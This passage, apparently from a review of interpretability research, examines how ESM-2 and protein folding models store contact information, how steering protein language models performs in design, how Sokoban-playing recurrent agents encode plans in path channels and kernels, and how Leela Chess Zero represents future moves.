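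To see what ESM-2 had stored, the team changed each amino acid in a protein to each of the 20 possible ones and recorded how the model's predictions shifted everywhere else. For a protein of length L, this gives an array of L × 20 × L × 20 numbers, which they call the categorical Jacobian. A strong link between two positions suggests that they touch in the folded protein. Biologists already calculate arrays of the same shape from a protein's relatives, so the two can be compared. On 1,431 proteins, the strongest long-range links from ESM-2 were real contacts 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the standard statistical method. The two arrays also became more alike as ESM-2 got bigger, up to a certain size.

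A final experiment tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs in order to predict that two segments touch. Zhang and colleagues hid everything except the two touching segments, each 11 amino acids long, and then revealed more of the sequence. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contact two and a half to three times as effectively as revealing random ones. The prediction often returned abruptly. In one starch-binding protein, ESM-2 failed to predict the contact between two helices far apart in the sequence when 13 extra amino acids were revealed beside each, but predicted it fully with 14.

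ESM-2's contact prediction looks much more like recognising a stored pattern than calculating forces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model stores statistics about pairs of short motifs. They haven't ruled out that it also stores whole folds, since a long enough stretch of sequence could let it recognise the entire protein. But they have shown that it can often predict a contact without the whole protein.

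All of these experiments changed the input and measured the output. They make some mechanisms much less likely, but they don't locate the stored statistics or show how the model combines them. Without knowledge of biology, there would have been no reason to think the isoform predictions were wrong.

### Changing proteins to break the predictions

Researchers can also test models on proteins that evolution would not produce. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* describes such a test for AlphaFold 3, RosettaFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which predict how proteins and small molecules fit together. In the test, glycine, which has almost no side chain, replaces the amino acids that hold a molecule in place. One of the two test proteins, CDK2, binds ATP, which is common in the training data. The other, MEK1, wasn't in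 any of the models' training sets, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorized examples.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports the kind of failure such tests are meant to detect, in which the predicted structure stays the same despite mutations that should change it. This matters outside interpretability. *AlphaInterp*, a study of AlphaFold 3, notes that many protein design tools build on these predictors. If the predictors mainly match patterns from their training data, the tools may share that limitation.

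A predictor can fail these tests and still use some physical quantities in its calculations. Checking that requires interventions inside the model.

### Interventions inside folding models

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) carried out such interventions on ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 in *Two Stages of Folding*. Each model's central part, the trunk, keeps one set of activations for single amino acids and another for pairs. It updates both sets over 48 blocks, and a final module converts the result into a three-dimensional structure.

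Researchers copied activations from a protein containing a hairpin (two strands lying side by side, joined by a tight turn) into a region of another protein that normally forms helices, and vice versa. When they copied both sets of activations at every block, the region took on the donor's shape in about 40% of some 10,000 attempts.

In the successful cases, the team then copied one set of activations at a single block. Copying activations for single amino acids worked only in the early blocks, and at best in about 40% of these cases, or 16% of all the original attempts. Copying activations for pairs became effective around block 25. Cutting the pathway from single amino acids to pairs in the early blocks almost eliminated the effect of an early copy, while cutting the reverse pathway there did little. So it seems that the early blocks move information about the sequence into the pair activations,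 and the later blocks use those to compute the shape.

Lu and colleagues also found that some of that information concerns electric charge. One direction in the activations separates positively charged amino acids from negatively charged ones. When they used it to push two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, some of the helices turned into hairpins in all three models. When they pushed both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms apart in ESMFold's prediction. Both effects are consistent with opposite charges attracting and like charges repelling.

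This is consistent with the evidence that ESM-2 relies on stored statistics. Opposite charges often face each other across the strands of natural hairpins, so a model could learn the rule from examples without learning anything more general about forces. A model that handles charge sensibly can also still mispredict an isoform.

The interventions were also quite unnatural. Lu and colleagues moved the pair activations by 20 standard deviations when they created hairpins by changing the distances between amino acids. The predictors gave the altered structures low confidence scores, and some interventions can produce broken chains or overlapping atoms. A program that searches for sequences to fit a given structure found none that would fold into the altered structures. The predictions clearly depend on charge and distance information in the trunk, but it is less clear how closely these experiments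 resemble what happens when the models fold a normal protein.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude that ESMFold has a similar division of labour between ESM-2 and the folding trunk. They trained a probe on the final layer of ESM-2 to predict which amino acids touch. Adding autoencoder features from the trunk raised by 0.318 the probability that the probe would rank a touching pair above a non-touching one, while properties of single amino acids were already available from ESM-2. They infer that the trunk computes the geometry. However, their probe used ESM-2's activations for single positions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention patterns, which link positions, was right 87% of the time. Some of the information that seems to appear in the trunk may therefore already be in ESM-2, in a form the probe couldn't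 read.

### Steering towards better proteins

The interventions on folding models changed the models' predictions, not actual proteins. This distinction is especially important in protein design, where the goal is a molecule that works in the laboratory.

Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) tested autoencoder features as a design tool in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*. They assumed that a laboratory could measure only 24 variants of a protein, and used those measurements to train a linear probe to predict from the features how well a variant works. They then increased the features with the largest weights in the probe and had ESM-2 produce new sequences from the altered activations. This method produced the best design on five of six datasets, outperforming random mutations and searches guided by ESM-2's ordinary activations or outputs.

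For five of the datasets, though, the scores came from another neural network, which the team had trained on existing laboratory measurements. They limited the designs to five mutations to keep that network's predictions reasonable, but the predictions could still be wrong.

The remaining dataset contains laboratory values for all combinations of amino acids at four positions in a bacterial protein, so the team could look up how well each design actually works. The best steered design scored 3.89 and the best random one 3.61, while neither ESM-2 search got above 1.69. The averages were 0.67 for steering and 0.33 for random mutation. With only 50 designs per method, steering's narrow lead for the best design could easily be luck. Random mutation also beat both ESM-2 searches, which suggests that the searches were weak baselines for this protein.

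Even a large success in the laboratory would mainly show that steering is a good way to find useful proteins. To support the claim that a feature controls zinc binding, for example, researchers would need to measure zinc binding both in proteins produced by steering with that feature and in proteins produced by steering equally strongly with other features.

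## How was planning found in Sokoban agents?

Checking whether steering a protein model has worked requires a laboratory, but in a game the agent's next moves show at once whether an intervention had the intended effect. Researchers have used the puzzle game Sokoban to test whether a network can learn to plan without having planning built in, and they have found part of the answer in the network's weights.

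### The puzzle and the network

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. Pushing one box onto its target can also block the only corridor to another. A player who always goes for the nearest reward will therefore fail many levels. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level efficiently.

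In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on up to 900,000 levels with four boxes each. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network plays and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights to make rewarded choices more likely. The network received a small reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every move. The training was "model-free", meaning that the network was not given a simulator of the game or a search procedure, which planning programs normally have.

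A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. Each of its channels is a grid laid out like the board, with one position per square. The most studied version of the DRC has three of these layers with 32 channels each, and it runs all three layers three times per move. Each run is called a tick. Information can therefore pass through nine layers of computation before the agent moves. Activity also carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation it began on an earlier move.

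### What behaviour could and couldn't show

Guez and colleagues chose a behaviourist approach to planning. They argued that a planner, whatever its internal workings, should handle new situations, learn from little data, and perform better with more time to compute.

The DRC did well on all three. It solved 99% of new levels of the easiest grade, compared with 96% for a large network without memory and 84% for the best rival network designed for planning. When the team trained it on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was just 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the levels it had trained on. The team also gave the network more time by forcing the agent to stand still at the start of a level while the network kept running. This raised the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

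In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found that six of these thinking steps raised its solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, reports solve rates of 76.6% without thinking steps and 81.3% with them. It also reports that a much weaker DRC, with one layer run once per move, improved from 28.1% to 33.9%. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to how well a network plays.

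Extra time would help any network that refines its answer gradually, even one that only refines a rule of thumb for the next move and represents nothing beyond that move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and look for the plan inside the network instead. Guez and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, asking whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should be denied that name because of how it works. That is a fair question about the word, but two networks that have behaved the same so far can still behave differently in an unusual level, as the two-pixel networks did on half-lit pixels.

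### Reading future moves from the network

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans, in their sense, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained another DRC for 250 million moves and probed it for two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which side the next time?
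- **Box push direction:** will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction the next time?

Each concept has five possible values for a square: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers assigned these values by letting the agent finish the level and then looking back at what it had done. The labels therefore describe the agent's behaviour rather than the game, so a probe can decode a plan perfectly even if the plan is bad.

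Each of the main probes had 160 weights and took only the 32 activations at one square of one layer as input, so it had little capacity to work out the agent's route itself. These probes did far better at every layer than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to their input barely helped, so the information about a square seems to be stored at that square.

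This baseline is rather easy to beat. The raw contents of one floor square don't show whether there is a box three squares away, while any convolutional network, even one with random weights, combines information from neighbouring squares. Probes on an untrained DRC would have been a stricter control. The team did track the network through the first 50 million moves of training, and found that the probes' accuracy rose together with the number of extra levels the agent solved when given extra time to compute. This is encouraging, although both would also rise if the agent were improving in general.

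Applying a probe to every square gives a map of arrows, which mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, often with one arrow missing or wrong. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an early route led through a corridor where the agent couldn't have got behind the box to push it, and a longer route later replaced that one. When the team added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in only three of the five examples they show. All of these examples were selected from handmade levels, so we can't use them to estimate how often the network behaves this way.

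Two other experiments measured this process. In 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of what it would later do became more accurate over those ticks. They also built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor that has another box at the far end. If the network works backwards from the end of the corridor, a longer corridor should require more thinking steps. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, with two steps at 10 squares and with three at 14.

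### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each of its five answers. The team added the list for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for a box's path, but each set consisted of 25 designs rotated and reflected.

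As a control, they did the same with lists from random probes, scaled to a similar size. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Layer | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's path, trained probes | Box's path, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

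The trained probes did better on average in every case, and their results hardly varied. But the random probes' results varied widely. Each test used only five random probes, and five success rates with an average of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 must include at least one above two-thirds. So at least one random direction sent the agent the long way round in most levels. This is probably easy to do because the levels offer only two routes, so anything that stops the agent taking the short one leaves only the long one. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, since random directions almost never worked there.

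In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels. They changed the activity at one square by just enough to alter the probe's answer, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. This worked 49.3% of the time for box directions and 7.1% for agent directions. The rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

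The results of 7.1% and more than 90% for the agent's path are compatible because the experiments used different interventions. Bush and colleagues, who reported the higher figure, altered several squares at every move and gave the agent a good alternative path. Taufeeque and colleagues altered one square, often to favour a move that made little sense, while the rest of the network's activity still supported a different move. Both sets of results support the use claim for box routes. For the agent's own path, the near-perfect scores come from levels built to make the intervention work.

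### Walking in circles

The 2024 study also found that Taufeeque and colleagues' agent sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. This lowers its reward, so training should have removed the behavior unless it helped the agent. The team suspected that it gives the network time to extend its plan before an irreversible push.

They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them beginning in the first five moves. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they made the agent stand still for as many moves as a cycle would have taken, it then followed the same path as it had after cycling for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to wait, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more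 the agent waited, while the total number of moves spent waiting or cycling stayed about the same.

The probe results are consistent with this explanation. Plans grew by 2.03 squares per move during cycles, compared with 1.37 at the same stage of other levels, and their accuracy improved faster (by 0.96 points per move instead of 0.60). Part of that difference may be an artefact, because plans at the start of a cycle were less accurate (51% against 68%) and had more room to improve. The experiments with waiting are better evidence because they changed what the agent could do.

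The same study suggests why thinking time helps. Without thinking steps, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early in the levels that it needed those steps to solve.

### Path channels

A probe mixes 32 or more channels together, so it doesn't reveal which of them matter. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues looked at all 96 channels of their network one by one and found that many could be read directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activity at a square means that a box there will later go right. (In some channels the activity is negative, or sits a square or so away from where it should be.)

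The team classified 59 of the channels as path channels. Of these, 20 track the routes of boxes, 10 track the agent's route, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mark targets, boxes, or the agent; eight carry the next move to the output; and 21 have no label because the team couldn't work out what they do.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves into a short-term one.

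The labels are good but approximate descriptions of the channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the visible board plus the moves that the agent and boxes later made. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels, compared with 0.21 from the visible board alone. It was 0.51 for agent channels and 0.48 for the combined ones. The unlabelled channels reached 0.40, so labelled and unlabelled channels differ less than the categories suggest. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because the prediction couldn't account for routes that the network considered and dropped.

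### How the weights build a route

Once the researchers knew which channels held the routes, they could read the weights between those channels, much as the curve team did for early and late curve detectors. In both networks, a small grid of weights called a kernel connects each pair of channels.

A small invented level shows how the parts work together. The box starts at A and the target is G. Walls surround the squares shown, except above A, left of A and left of E, where the agent can stand.

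| A (box) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | wall | wall |
| E | F | G (target) |

The first kernels respond to objects on the board. They activate both the "down" and "right" channels at A, because the box might go either way. They also activate "right" at F, because pushing the box right from there would put it on the target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these beginnings. A box pushed right from A arrives at B, so activity in the "right" channel spreads from A to B, and then to C. "Down" spreads from A to D in the same way. Other kernels work backwards, so "right" spreads from F to E, the square from which a box would reach F. A third type handles turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. It connects the push down from D with the push right from E, which completes the route down, down, right, right. The turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight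 ones, so the network tends to continue in a straight line until something blocks it.

To stop the extension, the network adds negative activity at walls, at targets and next to boxes, which cancels activity that would otherwise spread past them. At C, the box could not move right or down, so both channels become negative there.

The backward kernels that would have carried a positive value from C to B now carry the negative value, which lowers the value for "right" at B and then at A. Taufeeque and colleagues call this backtracking because it removes the last steps of a failed route and lets the network extend an alternative.

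Finally, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so that only the strongest survives. Researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Suppose that at every tick, a direction's activity at A increases by half the activity at the next square on its route and decreases by half its rival's activity at A, with negative results set to zero. (The real network's arithmetic is more complicated.) "Down" and "right" both start at 0.5. The next square on the "down" route has activity 0.6, and the next on the "right" route has sunk to −0.6:

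- Down: 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.55
- Right: 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.05, which becomes 0

At the next tick, no other direction competes with "down", and it rises to 0.85. The agent channels then copy the box's route, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand to push. Other channels pick out the first move.

In the real network, two equally good routes can start with almost equal activity. The "down" channel then tends to win because its connection to itself is slightly stronger, regardless of the level.

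### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased only what a group of channels had kept from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the most recent board. Erasing all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the difference in group size, the team also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

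That is strong evidence that the agent relies on the information the path channels retain. The other channels matter too, probably more than the experiment shows, because some of them, such as those that pass the next move to the output, are needed only within a single move.

The team also tried to change the agent's action by editing channels according to their labels. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the box probe from the 2024 study. For the agent's direction, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent results fit that conclusion, but the box results don't. A probe that works 82.5% of the time is clearly picking up something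 causal, and the channels did only 3.8 percentage points better. The main advantage of the path channels is that they led the researchers to the kernels.

The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that carry the next move to the output. This result confirms the channels' labels, but editing them is nearly the same as choosing the move directly, so it provides little evidence about planning.

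Other interventions tested individual steps of the mechanism. In one level with two good routes, removing the kernels between "down" and "right" left both routes active. To test backtracking, the researchers collected cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had faded next to a square with negative activity. When they made the negative value positive, the route survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term channels. They point out that negative values in the short-term channels serve other functions, including the competition between directions. That is plausible, and it means that pruning explains only about half of the fading in those channels.

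The researchers used the same account of the kernels to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level and to prefer the longer of two routes.

### What the account leaves out

Few networks that solve problems this difficult have had as much of their computation explained. There is evidence for all three kinds of claim: probes and channel labels for representation, interventions for use, and weights for much of the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues still describe their work as partial reverse-engineering.

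The neat extension kernels are averages. Individual kernels in the "box down" group often show the expected pattern, but most don't match it exactly. The team says most of the exceptions are shifted copies or have an extra square or two. The account also leaves out the ConvLSTM's separate memory cell, even though replacing the cell's contents with their average at the start of each move lowered performance by 21%. Nobody can yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses for no good reason.

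Most of the work concerns one trained network. The researchers also checked four others trained from different random weights, using an automatic method to label the channels. They found similar numbers of path channels in each, similar extension kernels on average, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most. On the main network, the automatic method agreed only moderately with the researchers' own labels (an F1 score of 73.7%). These checks make it unlikely that the path channels are an accident of one training run, but the researchers didn't repeat the ablations on these four networks. Bush and colleagues' similar findings in a separately trained DRC are further evidence, though one researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, worked on all three interpretability studies. Networks of a different design may solve Sokoban in another way.

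### Does this count as planning?

Whether the DRC plans depends on the definition of planning. It meets Guez and colleagues' standard, which concerns only behaviour. Under Bush and colleagues' standard, there is good evidence that it forms plans and acts on them, but their case that it also evaluates them rests mostly on selected pictures of routes that changed. The kernels strengthen that case because they encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of the game, and weaken routes that run into walls.

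It remains unproven whether the DRC predicts the state of the whole board after a series of pushes. A sceptic could therefore compare the activity spreading through its grid to water flowing through a maze, which reaches the exit without considering any routes. I think the comparison fails in one respect, because the DRC settles on a route before the agent moves, and the agent then follows that route for dozens of moves.

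The researchers' views have shifted on whether the DRC performs search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this, because they found neither competing plans held at the same time nor a value attached to each. In 2025 they found competing routes and argued that the strength of a path channel acts somewhat like a value. They also presented the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through optimisation of its own.

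The comparison with a value is imperfect because the path channels don't record a route's length. The agent loses reward with every move, so a true value would be lower for a longer route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because the kernels extend every route at the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

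## What do chess networks show about look-ahead?

Looking ahead in chess, unlike in Sokoban, means allowing for an opponent's replies. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Leela's network is much larger than the Sokoban agents, and its developers built it to win games rather than to study planning.

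### A chess player without its search

Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search program uses these outputs to explore many sequences of moves, then plays the move it explored most.

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network alone, without the search. It receives one position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. A network can play well this way. Without search, a bot using a slightly smaller version of this network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

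Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a text transformer does for each word or piece of a word. It receives the board directly, whereas language models trained on written chess moves have to infer the position from the moves. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. If the network also represents later moves, the obvious place to look for them is in the activations at the squares those moves involve.

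Leela's developers trained its policy network to match the results of searches. This makes it plausible that the network looks ahead, but does not prove it, because the network could have learned to predict what a search would recommend without searching.

### What a solved puzzle can settle

Chess puzzles provide an external standard for the right move. Each puzzle in the Lichess collection has a single winning move and a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. When the sequence ends in forced checkmate, anyone can confirm the answer by trying every reply. Otherwise the answer depends on the evaluation of an engine that plays far better than any human.

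In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and a rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. (They count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.) A player could find the knight move by working through this sequence, or by having learned that giving up a knight near the enemy king tends to work when a rook can reach the edge of the board. Either method solves the puzzle, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the network uses.

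The principal variation also predicts where a network that looks ahead should store information. In this puzzle, information stored at h4 should affect the network's choice of move before any rook reaches that square.

### Patching the square of a future move

From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues selected those in which look-ahead seemed most likely. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves more than a 10% chance. They also kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the sequence of moves was fairly forced. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

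Activation patching required a second version of each position that differed in a subtle but decisive way. A program added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece, and kept only the changes that stopped Leela from choosing the winning move but barely affected the weak network. This filter was meant to target whatever Leela does that a shallow player can't.

They then copied the activations at one square in one layer from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original. They measured the damage as the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability. Copying the square where the board had changed did the most damage in the early layers, while in the late layers the most damaging square was the one where the first move lands. This must be so, because the output reads the move's score from that square.

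In between, the landing square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce it from 50% to 37%.

This is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on information stored at that square. It is weaker evidence that the information is about a future move, because the square where a checkmate will happen is probably important for many other reasons, such as being near the king.

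### Following the information

Leela has 360 attention heads, which carry information between input positions in a transformer. Patching one head at a time showed that L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest effect. This head often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first.

Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set just one of them to zero, the weight connecting the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The connection is clearly important in some puzzles, but the network doesn't need it in most.

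Other heads have attention patterns that match the way a piece moves. A "rook head", for example, connects squares along ranks and files. The researchers looked through examples and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move.

To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that would land there. In the example, they blocked what the rook heads carry out of h4, except to the square the rook would come from. They used only puzzles that continued beyond the third move. In 60% of these, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

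This is the most convincing experiment. It suggests that Leela computes something about a rook on h4 while the rook is still elsewhere. If h4 mattered only because it is close to the king, there would be no obvious reason for the rook heads to matter more than the bishop heads.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move from that of the first. If *h_y* is the list of activations at square *y*, and *f* is the first move's landing square, the probe gives each square the score

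score(*y*) = (*U h_y*) · (*V h_f*)

where *U* and *V* are tables of weights learned by the probe. The formula has the same form as the one that attention heads use to decide which squares to connect. On puzzles not used for training, the highest-scoring square was the correct one 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe can't be working out the answer mostly by itself.

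### How much the filtering limits the result

The experiments support the claims that Leela represents future moves and uses those representations, but only in a small and unusual set of positions. Each has a single winning move that a strong network finds and a weak one misses, while most chess positions have no single winning move at all. Jenner and colleagues say they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

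Discarding the puzzles that Leela failed was reasonable, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a winning line it hasn't found. But it means the probe's high accuracy applies only to puzzles Leela solved. The weak network's failure on a puzzle also doesn't prove that the puzzle requires look-ahead, because a larger network could solve it just by having learned more patterns.

The filters also favoured puzzles with sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, mostly because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the single connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined. So the best-documented part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

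Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had little effect. This is awkward for any account of look-ahead, since looking ahead in chess largely consists of anticipating replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles were too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. They acknowledge that they don't know what algorithm Leela uses and didn't test whether it compares different lines, which they would call search.

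### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both how look-ahead depends on puzzle type and the question of alternatives. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a puzzle labelled 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three land on different squares.

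Head L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, and no head stood out in 123. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, whereas another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines without checkmate. These differences suggest several partly separate mechanisms instead of one general look-ahead procedure. But L12H12 often responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred at moves one to three or moves three to five. This is some evidence of a reusable rule, though Cruz found exceptions.

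Cruz reports that Leela processes information up to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, but the evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle, but almost none in others. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, so Leela represents them, but patching still gave no sign that its choice of move depends directly on them.

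Cruz studied alternatives using positions in which Leela did not clearly favor either of two first moves, each leading to a clear line. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met his conditions. Damaging the activations on the square where one first move lands made Leela more likely to choose the other. This is expected, because the output computes each move's score from its landing square, and the probabilities must sum to one. Damaging the third move of one line also often made the first move of the other line more likely. This result is more informative, because it suggests that Leela represents both continuations and that each affects the choice.

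The experiment doesn't establish that Leela searches, because it doesn't show that Leela assigns a value to each line and compares them. Cruz concedes that he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban researchers could draw a stronger conclusion because they interpreted the weights that extend a route from square to square, which nobody has done for Leela's look-ahead.

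### Puzzles the network solves and then forgets

All of this work concerned positions where Leela finds the right move or comes close. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a kind of failure instead in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They asked which move Leela would choose if it stopped partway through its computation.

The researchers used a technique called the logit lens. To read layer 9, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the network's normal output stage, which turned it into move probabilities. When they used each layer's probabilities to play games in a tournament, strength rose steadily from a rating of 351 for the input alone to 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. This suggests that the readings are meaningful, even though the middle layers weren't trained to feed the output stage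 directly.

In many puzzles, the right first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier correct moves had been played.

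However, a layer could pick the right move by luck, because early layers tend to favour simple captures and 78% of the right moves in forgotten puzzles are captures. Two findings make luck an unlikely explanation for most of these puzzles. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the final layer's last step. When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles, the results were similar to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

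| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Leela's estimated chance of winning, before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Leela's estimated chance of winning, after the right first move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

In the strictest test, Sandmann and colleagues checked whether look-ahead was responsible for the correct choice at the second-to-last layer. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which that layer had the right answer and patching showed a clear effect of the third move's square. When they cut the single connection in L12H12, the right move was no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because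 the information can travel by other paths. They show that the earlier layers' answer depends on look-ahead in a substantial minority of these puzzles, but not whether it does in the rest.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the final layer doesn't simply discard a win that the rest of Leela's network has fully detected. Before the first move, Leela estimates its chance of winning at only about one in five. It detects the win much more often after the right move is played, when it can evaluate the new position from scratch.

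### Steering against caution

In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

They measured this with Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose hand-written formulas score properties such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a property, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability a layer gave that move. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less emphasis on attack.

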